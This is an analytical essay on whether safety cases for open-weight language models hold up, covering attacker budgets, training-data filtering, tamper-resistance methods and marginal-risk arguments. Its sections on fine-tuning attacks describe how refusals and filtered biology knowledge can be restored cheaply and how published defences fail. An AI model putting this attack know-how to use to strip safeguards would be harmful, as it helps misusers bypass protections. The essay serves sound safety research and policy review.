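A budget in dollars needs a date. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computing, and training methods improve, so the same result takes less computing. If the computing that a dollar buys grows by a factor h each year, and the efficiency of training by a factor a, then after t years a sum B does the work of

B × (h × a)^t

at the prices and with the methods of the first year. With h = 1.35 and a = 3, a million dollars does the work of about $66 million after three years.

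The current estimate for h is somewhat higher. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Most of the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These are purchase prices, but an attacker would probably rent, and rents may not fall as quickly because they also depend on demand.

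Estimates of *a*, the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed performance falls each year, vary far more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which that computing halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, bases its figure on the models that reached each score with the least computing.

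*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate at the low end. Earlier work had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models one at a time and measured how much more computing the models then needed. These measurements, together with estimates from other papers, explained a gain of less than a factor of 100 at small scale, or at most a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most of the rest came from innovations that save more computing as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

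A million dollars buys a fairly large training run by the standards of those experiments. The 365,000 H100-hours in the table above are enough for more than 10^23 operations, even at a tenth of the chip's top speed. For runs of about 10^23 operations, Epoch AI estimates a 2.23-fold gain per year, based on the results of Gundlach and colleagues. That estimate requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from the experiments, a step Epoch AI calls heroic.

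The next table uses 1.49 for hardware throughout.

| Assumption about training efficiency | Gain per year (a) | What $1 million does the work of after three years |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement, only cheaper computing | 1 | $3.3 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 at most | $12 million at most |
| Epoch AI's reading of their results for larger runs | 2.23 | $37 million |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7 | $65 million |
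| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | $3.3 billion |
| MIRI | 60 | $715 billion |

The 8.4-month estimate gives almost the same answer as the rounder numbers above, because its slower progress in methods offsets its faster progress in hardware. The last row shows that the highest rate can't plausibly continue for three years. Even Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from $26 million to more than $400 billion, so nobody can use these figures to predict when a claim will fail.

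All of these rates also describe people who train a new model. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b in 2028 will start with the design and basic knowledge that OpenAI gave it in 2025. Later improvements in model design won't help them, but cheaper chips, better fine-tuning methods and better training data will. Epoch AI thinks better data, including text written by other models, may account for most of the measured progress, and some of that would carry over to fine-tuning. It also says there is too little public information to estimate progress in the later stages of training. For an attacker with old weights, the first row is probably a reasonable minimum, and the true figure could be several times higher.

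OpenAI used its best internal methods in its test, which put the test ahead of what the public could do at the time. If outsiders learn comparable methods in less than a year, as the short lag between open and closed models suggests, that lead will not last three years.

A developer could try to widen the margin by testing with a larger budget. Matching an attacker who spends $1 million three years later would cost $3.3 million on the lowest estimate, more than half the cost of training gpt-oss-120b at current rents. At the 8.4-month rate, it would cost $65 million, about 11 times the cost of training the model. A developer seems unlikely to spend either amount on a model it gives away.

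### How long the claim has to hold

The allowance for improvements that Buhl and colleagues describe works as an expiry condition for the safety case. It has a practical effect for a hosted model because, if the new case fails, the developer can withdraw the model or keep it running with stricter filters or fewer users.

Once a model's weights are published, the expiry of its safety case triggers no action, although a new assessment could still be a useful warning to governments or to companies that host the model. So either the claim has to hold for as long as people keep usable copies, which may be decades, or the developer has to explain why the claim's failure won't matter by the time it happens.

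The usual explanation is that newer models will have overtaken the old one. In Raschka's comparison, the strongest open-weight model is newer than gpt-oss-120b, so an attacker who wants the most capable downloadable model would choose that one. The growth of the attacker budget also supports this explanation. At the 8.4-month rate and with cheaper chips, the computing to train a model like gpt-oss-120b would cost about $90,000 after three years, compared with $5.8 million now. Many more people could then train such a model themselves, and the published weights would save them less. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that these falling costs could move dangerous training to small computing clusters that nobody monitors. For a safety case about one release, the same trend means that the release eventually makes little difference.

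Running costs also give attackers a reason to switch to newer models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that running open models at a given level of performance becomes about three times more efficient each year, not counting cheaper hardware. Much of this gain goes to people who switch to a newer model. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts at a task would therefore usually do better to switch than to keep retrying with gpt-oss.

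This reasoning works only if the newer model has as few controls as the old one. A stronger hosted model with good monitoring doesn't replace an open-weight model for someone who wants to avoid being noticed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who make such material evidently value being able to modify a model and use it unobserved, and open-weight models still offer that when better services appear.

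An old model can also remain useful for a task after better models exist, as long as it has the level of ability the task needs. One that runs on a single graphics processor may be more convenient than its successors. The developer's argument depends on which model reaches the needed level first. If a newer open-weight model does, fine-tuning gpt-oss to the same level later adds little. This order is likely because old weights benefit from only part of the progress in AI, but a model that is cheap to run and that many people know how to modify could still widen access.

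The argument also depends on other developers continuing to publish stronger models. If governments or companies decided in 2027 that open-weight models had become too dangerous and ended their release, the strongest models already published would remain the best available to anyone who wanted to avoid controls and could not train their own. Attackers would then have good reason to spend their growing budgets on those models. A publisher who relies on stronger models overtaking its own is therefore relying on later releases that may be unsafe.

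## Deep Ignorance and safeguards built into the weights

A developer cannot limit the resources an attacker uses, but it may be able to increase the resources a successful attack requires. One way is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. If the model was never trained on the material, the attacker has to train it on the subject.

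This would also make for a better safety argument, because under the template by Goemans and colleagues, a model may count as unable if it does not know the answer, but not if it knows the answer and refuses to give it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without material related to biological threats. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models.

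### Filtering the training data

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive areas of biology. About 92% of the main training data passes this stage unflagged. In the second stage, a small language model trained to recognise sensitive documents classifies the flagged ones, and those it classes as harmless return to the training data.

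On labelled test documents, the term list caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but between 42% and 56% of what it flagged was harmless, depending on the test set. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their "strong" filter skips the second stage and drops every flagged document. Their "weak" filter does the same for the main training data and uses the second stage only for a final phase of training on higher-quality text.

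Running both filtering stages on all the data took less than 1% of the computing operations that training took. It took a larger share of the chip time, about 2,900 chip-hours (a day and a half on 80 H100s) compared with about 15,600 to train one model, probably because the search for terms runs on ordinary processors while the H100s sit idle. But a developer has to filter a dataset only once and can then train several models on it.

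Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model had the same design and amount of training, so differences in the models' knowledge should come from the filter.

The researchers measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what a biological weapons project would need. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

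| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options not shown together | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. On multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Filtering hardly changed general knowledge.

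These small models knew little biology to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size from Meta, scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work on a model that learns more from each document.

The filter may also weaken the model more than the general scores suggest. Its list includes terms such as "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary medical writing, so a vaccine researcher would probably notice gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers checked high-school and college biology separately, but left virology out of that check because it overlaps with the material they wanted to remove.

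### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on sensitive biology papers for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens. The models showed substantial resistance throughout. The researchers estimate that these models withstood fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining, the long first phase of training. None of the ten earlier studies they list had tested a safeguard for more than 3,000 steps.

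Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the filter's effect either. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not increase their knowledge of the sensitive topics. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working during the same training. This matters for open-weight models because most people who fine-tune them don't intend to remove their safeguards and may not notice if they do.

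A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

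How serious this limit is depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. If so, an ignorant model with a search tool would still be worse than a knowledgeable one. They know of no direct test of this in large models. A safety case that relies on filtering therefore has to identify which dangerous information is already easy to find, because the filter gives little protection against the use of that information.

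Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had removed toxic and other harmful text from its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts to help with virology, and those facts come from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to comply needs no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking, which are closely tied to those defenders use.

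### The price of 10,000 steps

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it is cheap. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the attack needs about

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does that in roughly nine hours, which costs about $24 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. The real runs were less efficient and took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip. At the H100 price, those 34 chip-hours would still cost only about $93.

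The attacker in OpenAI's analysis of gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget. One million dollars would pay for more than 10,000 fine-tuning runs at $93 each, or for training the whole 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch, without a filter, 23 times at about $43,000 each. A safeguard in the weights can't add more to an attacker's costs than the price of training a replacement, which is low for a model this small. Fine-tuning a larger model costs more, but still little compared with the attacker's budget. With 100 billion weights, all used for every token, the same 300 million tokens would cost about $350.

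The $93 attack did not fully succeed, so that figure is closer to a minimum cost for that kind of attack than to the cost of breaking the safeguard. The experiment did not test what $1,000 or $10,000 would achieve. Buhl and colleagues allow for further training that uses a tenth of the original computing. For this model, that would be 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as the researchers tried, and would cost roughly $4,300.

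O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is no obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost. They expect data to be the bottleneck. Their attack used an existing collection of 24,453 papers, and the WMDP datasets and tests together had cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that a good fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert time, and that hazardous material would be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used.

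That would stop many individuals, but an attacker with a million dollars could afford it. Only one attacker would need to do it, because datasets are as easy to copy as weights. The dataset is the attacker's largest expense, and also the least certain, because nobody has measured how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it does.

### Why the biology cut made no clear difference to gpt-oss

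OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It reused a filter for hazardous material from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the biology cut, after training both models in the same way not to refuse requests. The two did about equally well in biology, but o4-mini should have done better if the cut had worked.

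The two teams did different things, which may explain why this seems to contradict Deep Ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject from the data, while the cut at OpenAI reduced how often it appeared. Suppose 200 documents in a dataset state the same fact. Cutting the dataset in half leaves about 100 of them, which may be plenty for a model to learn the fact, while a filter that catches 98% leaves four.

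The Deep Ignorance comparison was also better controlled, because its models differed only in their data. OpenAI compared two separate products, and any other difference between them could have hidden an effect of the cut. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether o4-mini's data had gone through the GPT-4o filter. If it had, the comparison tested only the halving, not the filter.

Model size and the choice of test may also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models and may need fewer examples to learn a fact. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more efficiently need more extensive filtering. OpenAI's biology tests also reward reasoning about experiments, which a model can partly learn from other sciences, while WMDP-Bio mostly tests recall.

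Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how a developer does it, and that developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison. (O'Brien and Casper led both that paper and *Deep Ignorance*.) A statement in a release report that the developer "filtered" its data is therefore weak evidence. A reviewer would need to know how much material the filter removed, how much it missed, and how the model scored after someone tried to restore the missing knowledge.

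### Safeguards added after pretraining

Filtering requires a developer to decide before the main training run what the model should not know. Training a model on unfiltered data and making it tamper-resistant afterwards would be more convenient. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong results for this approach. Its method, TAR, repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the attack would have been less effective.

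On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TAR lowered the score on biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the average score after the attack was still only 35.2%. An older method for removing knowledge initially lowered the score to 31.2%, but the attacks brought it back up to 64.9%.

TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning still overcame the protection, and expected later work to fix this.

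Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), as did Che and colleagues in 2025. As O'Brien and colleagues summarise the two studies, TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, and the protected model wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues cite the work by Qi and colleagues as evidence that results depend heavily on the attacker's training settings. An attack that fails with one set of settings may succeed with another, so a developer that tries only a few can easily conclude that a defence is strong when the attack was just badly tuned.

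In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by searching for good settings separately for each model and attack, usually with 40 trials. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies but gives nonsensical answers poses little threat.

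At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score for its Llama model by 0.12, the clearest benefit of the five defences. But that model's general knowledge score was 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. This was partly because it no longer gave its answers in the requested format, but mostly because the answers were wrong.

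Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three base models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two of the defences against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One of them cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but against the full-strength attack the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. The defences can therefore protect against light or accidental tampering, but they add very little to a safety case about deliberate misuse.

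Most of the models Hossain and colleagues tested were small, but the two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to tamper with. The study tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, not filtered models, so its results don't apply to Deep Ignorance. The history of TAR is still a reason for caution, because O'Brien and colleagues, like the developers of TAR, chose the attacks on their own models. They say that other attacks would probably do better.

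### Counting the updates until an attack succeeds

In October 2026 another group retested the Deep Ignorance models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, begin with a formal definition of what a tamper-resistant model should resist. Let θ be the released weights, and let θ_t be the weights after t updates of an attack A. The loss L measures how badly the model does on the attacker's data, averaged over any randomness in the attack. The attack succeeds once the loss falls to a chosen threshold ε. The model's resistance is then

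τ(θ, A) = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ ε.

If the attack never succeeds, τ is infinite. The resistance to a family of attacks is the smallest τ among them, because an attacker will use whichever works fastest.

The definition allows a claim of resistance to be converted into a dollar cost. In the runs by O'Brien and colleagues, each update covered about 33,000 tokens, which costs about a quarter of a cent on the nine-hour estimate above. A safeguard would have to hold for some 16 million updates before breaking it cost as much as training the model from scratch. However, the definition leaves out the price of data and the attacker's time.

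Testing measures τ only for the attacks that somebody tried. A developer would like a certificate, which is a guaranteed minimum τ for a whole family of attacks, derived from some measurable property of the released model. For a model trained on filtered data, an obvious candidate is how little information the weights contain about the dangerous material. If they contain none, an attacker may need many updates to add it.

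Rosati and colleagues prove that this does not follow. Their simplest counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. The input X is either +1 or −1, the model outputs a × X, and the attacker wants the output to equal X. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1 and makes the model perfect. The absence of information alone therefore cannot guarantee that an attack will take more than one update.

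The example is artificial, but related knowledge does make new material easier to learn. A Spanish speaker who has never seen a word of Portuguese will still learn it quickly. A model that has read a great deal of permitted biology may likewise learn the withheld biology quickly.

The result of an attack also depends on how the weights are arranged. For example, before the attack, a model that outputs a × b × X gives 0 for every input and contains no information, whether a = 0 and b = 1 or both weights are 0. In the first case, one update again makes the model perfect. In the second, the slope is zero in every direction, so the same attack never changes the weights.

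Similarly, developers can rescale some of a large model's weights without changing any output, and the rescaled model may learn faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues did this to the Deep Ignorance models and then trained them on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
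| Strong filter, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model learned less than the unfiltered one, but it caught up on the training questions after rescaling. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the sensitive material. Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for learning speed.

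The results support a weaker conclusion. An attacker cares more about new questions than memorised ones, and on the held-out questions the rescaled filtered model was still 6 percentage points behind the unfiltered model. With three runs and a spread of about 5 points, that gap may be noise. Also, only the filtered model was rescaled. If rescaling can speed up the unfiltered model too, part of the filter's advantage would return. The runs were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment, and they used plain gradient descent, the simplest training method. Rosati and colleagues note that other methods need their own analysis.

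Even so, the retest weakens the evidence for a safety case. Rescaling needs no data and almost no computation, yet it removed more than half of the filtered model's disadvantage on new questions. The 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported therefore apply to one arrangement of the weights, and a developer relying on such a figure should look for the arrangement that learns fastest.

Filtering can still slow an attack, and the proof by Rosati and colleagues rules out only a guarantee based on missing information alone. A valid guarantee would have to limit how much progress an attack can make at every update, including after the model has begun to change. Earlier papers led by Rosati studied guarantees of this kind under specific assumptions about the attack. A developer who used one in a safety case would have to defend those assumptions for as long as people keep copies of the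 weights.

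## Inkling and the claim that a release adds little risk

A developer whose safeguards may not last can still argue that removing them gives attackers little beyond what they can already download. Thinking Machines made this argument for two models it published in July 2026, Inkling on the 15th and Inkling-Small on the 30th. Both accept text, images and audio, and anyone may use and modify them. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion for each token, while Inkling-Small has 276 billion and uses 12 billion.

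OpenAI argued mainly that gpt-oss stays below a danger threshold, and added a claim about marginal risk. The argument for Inkling rests almost entirely on marginal risk. Thinking Machines explains that neither Inkling model is among the most capable, so the main question was whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. It concluded that this was unlikely.

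### What Thinking Machines tested and what it published

The company's own tests covered three areas. The first was what the models know about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they can use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second was broader misuse, including harmful tasks that use software tools. For the third, the testers paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and sound. In every area, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

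Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tried to make it break Thinking Machines' rules for its behaviour, and Handshake AI examined how it treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

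The third kind of evidence is a fine-tuning study. Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

None of these comparisons includes numbers, and neither Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) nor its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives a score for weapons or hacking. The company doesn't name the models it used for comparison in those areas, say how large a difference would count as "material", or describe how much fine-tuning it did. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the first model card is much shorter than those American AI companies usually provide.

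The cards do give refusal scores. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test, Inkling scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36%. But an attacker can train refusals away, so these scores are weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

Inkling's general test scores offer some indirect support. On every general test where the card compares Inkling with other open models, at least one of them scored higher. The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Z.AI's GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. Command-line work is close to what hacking requires, so Inkling is probably not ahead in hacking either. The inference is weaker for biology, because none of these tests measures laboratory troubleshooting, the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest ahead of other open models.

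### Where the marginal-risk test comes from

The test goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. At the time, some studies warned that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and critics replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a risk should work through six steps:

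1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two examples themselves, and judged that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws automatically, but considerable risk when used to make fake sexual images of real people. The second result shows that the test does not always favor open models.

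In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea in a report to the president. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of that report, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies, and the risk from open models already published. The agency adds that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another. It also warns that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a release. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* nevertheless advised against restricting weights at that point, and recommended monitoring and keeping the option to restrict them later.

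Most experts still accept the comparison in 2026, but few treat it as sufficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as one approach that is complex in practice. Tse and colleagues recommend it and observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline. According to Casper and colleagues, it remains unclear how much risk open models add over closed ones.

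The US government has gone further in favour of open models. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary review process for the most capable models. The process reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The government had still not published the rules in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether the exemption rested on an assessment of marginal risk.

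### Four premises behind the Inkling argument

Laid out as a safety case, the argument looks roughly like this:

- Top claim: publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small adds no material risk.
  - Baseline: existing open-weight models are the right comparison.
  - Elicitation: the testers tried equally hard to bring out the dangerous abilities of all the models they compared.
  - Ease of use: the new models do not make existing abilities easier to use.
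  - Other releases: publication does not change what other developers publish.

Comparing Inkling with open models is a stricter test than comparing it with closed models, which are more capable and would make it look weaker. It also fits the threat, since an attacker can run open models without being monitored. Kapoor and colleagues suggest another baseline, the same model available only through an API. Thinking Machines already offers Inkling through Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, and accepts that hosting carries less risk than publishing weights. But the difference matters only if Inkling gives an attacker something that other downloadable models do not, so this baseline still requires a comparison with open models.

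The open baseline also moves quickly. Inkling's card compares it with Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. By late September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 among the leading open models. It also cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Skills that only closed models have today may therefore be part of the baseline next year.

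Thinking Machines reports training the models to stop refusing, but does not report the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The study therefore shows roughly what Inkling can do without its refusals, but not what it could do after a funded attacker trained it further.

Thinking Machines also does not say whether it removed the other models' refusals. If it didn't, the tests understate what those models can do, as OpenAI's tests did for the rivals of gpt-oss. That would strengthen the argument that the release adds little risk, but the overall risk would be higher, because the models anyone can already download would be more dangerous than they appear.

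Two models with equal scores can pose different risks if one is much easier to run or adapt. For example, people had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, but open image models let users without any skill make them of specific people. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, customisability or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It found no meaningful increase in access, but publishes no measurements.

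The hardware requirements allow a rough check of the claim that a release adds little risk. In compressed form, Inkling needs eight H200 chips, or four of the newer B300s. Inkling-Small needs two H200s or one B300, yet it beats the larger model on several tests, including software repair (80.2% compared with 77.6%) and graduate-level science (89.5% compared with 87.2%). Inkling-Small, released two weeks after Inkling, thus made similar ability much cheaper to run. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of nearly the same size, scores the same on a general index, so Inkling-Small was not the first model to offer this level of ability with such low hardware requirements.

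Audio is a possible exception. MiMo V2.5, the only other open model with audio scores on the two cards, scores lower than both Inklings on all three audio tests, and much lower on one (30.4%, compared with 56.6% for Inkling). This probably matters little for weapons, but it could matter for telephone fraud, a risk that a comparison of weapons knowledge would miss.

**Other releases.** Inkling's history counts against the last premise. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Inkling then scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on most of the coding and reasoning tests in the card. Nobody has shown how much that data contributed, but developers can evidently use a published model to help train another, and they can use Inkling in the same way.

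A release can also affect other developers' decisions. Once Inkling is available, it becomes part of the baseline for every later model, so a competitor with a slightly better model can cite Inkling and claim that its own release adds almost no risk.

### How seven acceptable releases cross a danger line

Suppose that on a test of dangerous ability, serious danger begins 20 points above today's best open model. Suppose also that every developer follows a rule that lets them publish a model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model at the time.

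| Release | Lead over the best open model at the time | Lead over today's best | Distance to the danger line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 points | 3 points | 17 points |
| Third | 3 points | 9 points | 11 points |
| Sixth | 3 points | 18 points | 2 points |
| Seventh | 3 points | 21 points | 1 point past it |

All seven releases follow the rule. If each release may add s points and the danger threshold is D points away, reaching it takes D/s releases, rounded up. With steps of 5 points, four releases are enough. Steps of this size are realistic, since the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 in SecureBio's biology tests. They are also hard to detect. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a developer could honestly report that a model 3 points ahead was comparable to its rivals.

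This can happen without any developer publishing more than two of the seven releases, since four developers could share them.

Wallace and colleagues warn in the gpt-oss paper that a series of open releases could push the frontier up to High or Critical levels without any clear jump, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI made a claim about absolute risk for gpt-oss, but Thinking Machines has not published one for Inkling.

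A defender of the marginal test could answer that it is meant to measure added harm, and that test scores are only a proxy for this. If the seventh release is the one that makes an attack possible, its marginal risk is by definition large, and a proper analysis would rule it out. But the developer would have to know where the danger begins, and could then check the absolute level directly. If danger instead rises gradually with ability, no release in the series stands out.

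The danger line can also move. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that better defences may allow society to cope with more capable models. If defences raised the line by 1 point for every release in the example, the models would take ten releases to reach it. If defences raised it by 3 points, the models would never reach it. A developer who relies on better defences has to show that they are improving fast enough.

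The same 2025 edition states that, to avoid this problem, the marginal test needs a stable limit on tolerable risk, set before anyone starts comparing. Few companies have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' safety policies and gave almost all of them less than 10% for defining their risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%. Thinking Machines says it plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping.

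A cruder remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Suppose the developers in the example had agreed that no model may score more than 10 points above today's best open model. The first three releases would pass and the fourth, at 12 points, would fail. Tse and colleagues propose a softer version, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. But their framework also allows lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which keeps rising, so a model well below it in 2028 could be more dangerous than anything available in 2026.

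### When withholding a model changes little

The best argument for the marginal test is that withholding a model does not hinder attackers who can download an equally useful one. Withholding Inkling would have left GLM 5.2 available and deprived researchers and companies of a model they could inspect and adapt, with little or no gain in safety.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula. Suppose a group of people would find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of λ per year, and q is how useful the model is to them. Publishing it immediately then raises the capability they can expect to have after t years by

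q × e^(−λt).

Commey's example values of λ, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders. With these values, publication adds 15% of the model's usefulness for sophisticated attackers at the two-year mark and 25% for defenders, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. For opportunistic attackers, who cannot steal or copy a model, λ is close to zero, so they gain almost all of the model's usefulness.

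The result for opportunists limits the defence, because they have to wait until the weights of a model with the capability are public. The common argument that withholding is pointless because a capability exists in closed models, or because a rival will publish it soon, may therefore hold for a state but not for an opportunist. Once such weights are public, every group has a substitute, and publishing a second model of the same kind adds almost nothing for any of them.

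The defence therefore holds if an equivalent model is already downloadable, is as cheap and easy to use, and remains equivalent after an attacker fine-tunes both. Even then, a second dangerous model makes it harder to limit the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from download sites as a significant barrier for many casual misusers. If ten equivalent models are available, the sites have to remove all ten for the same effect.

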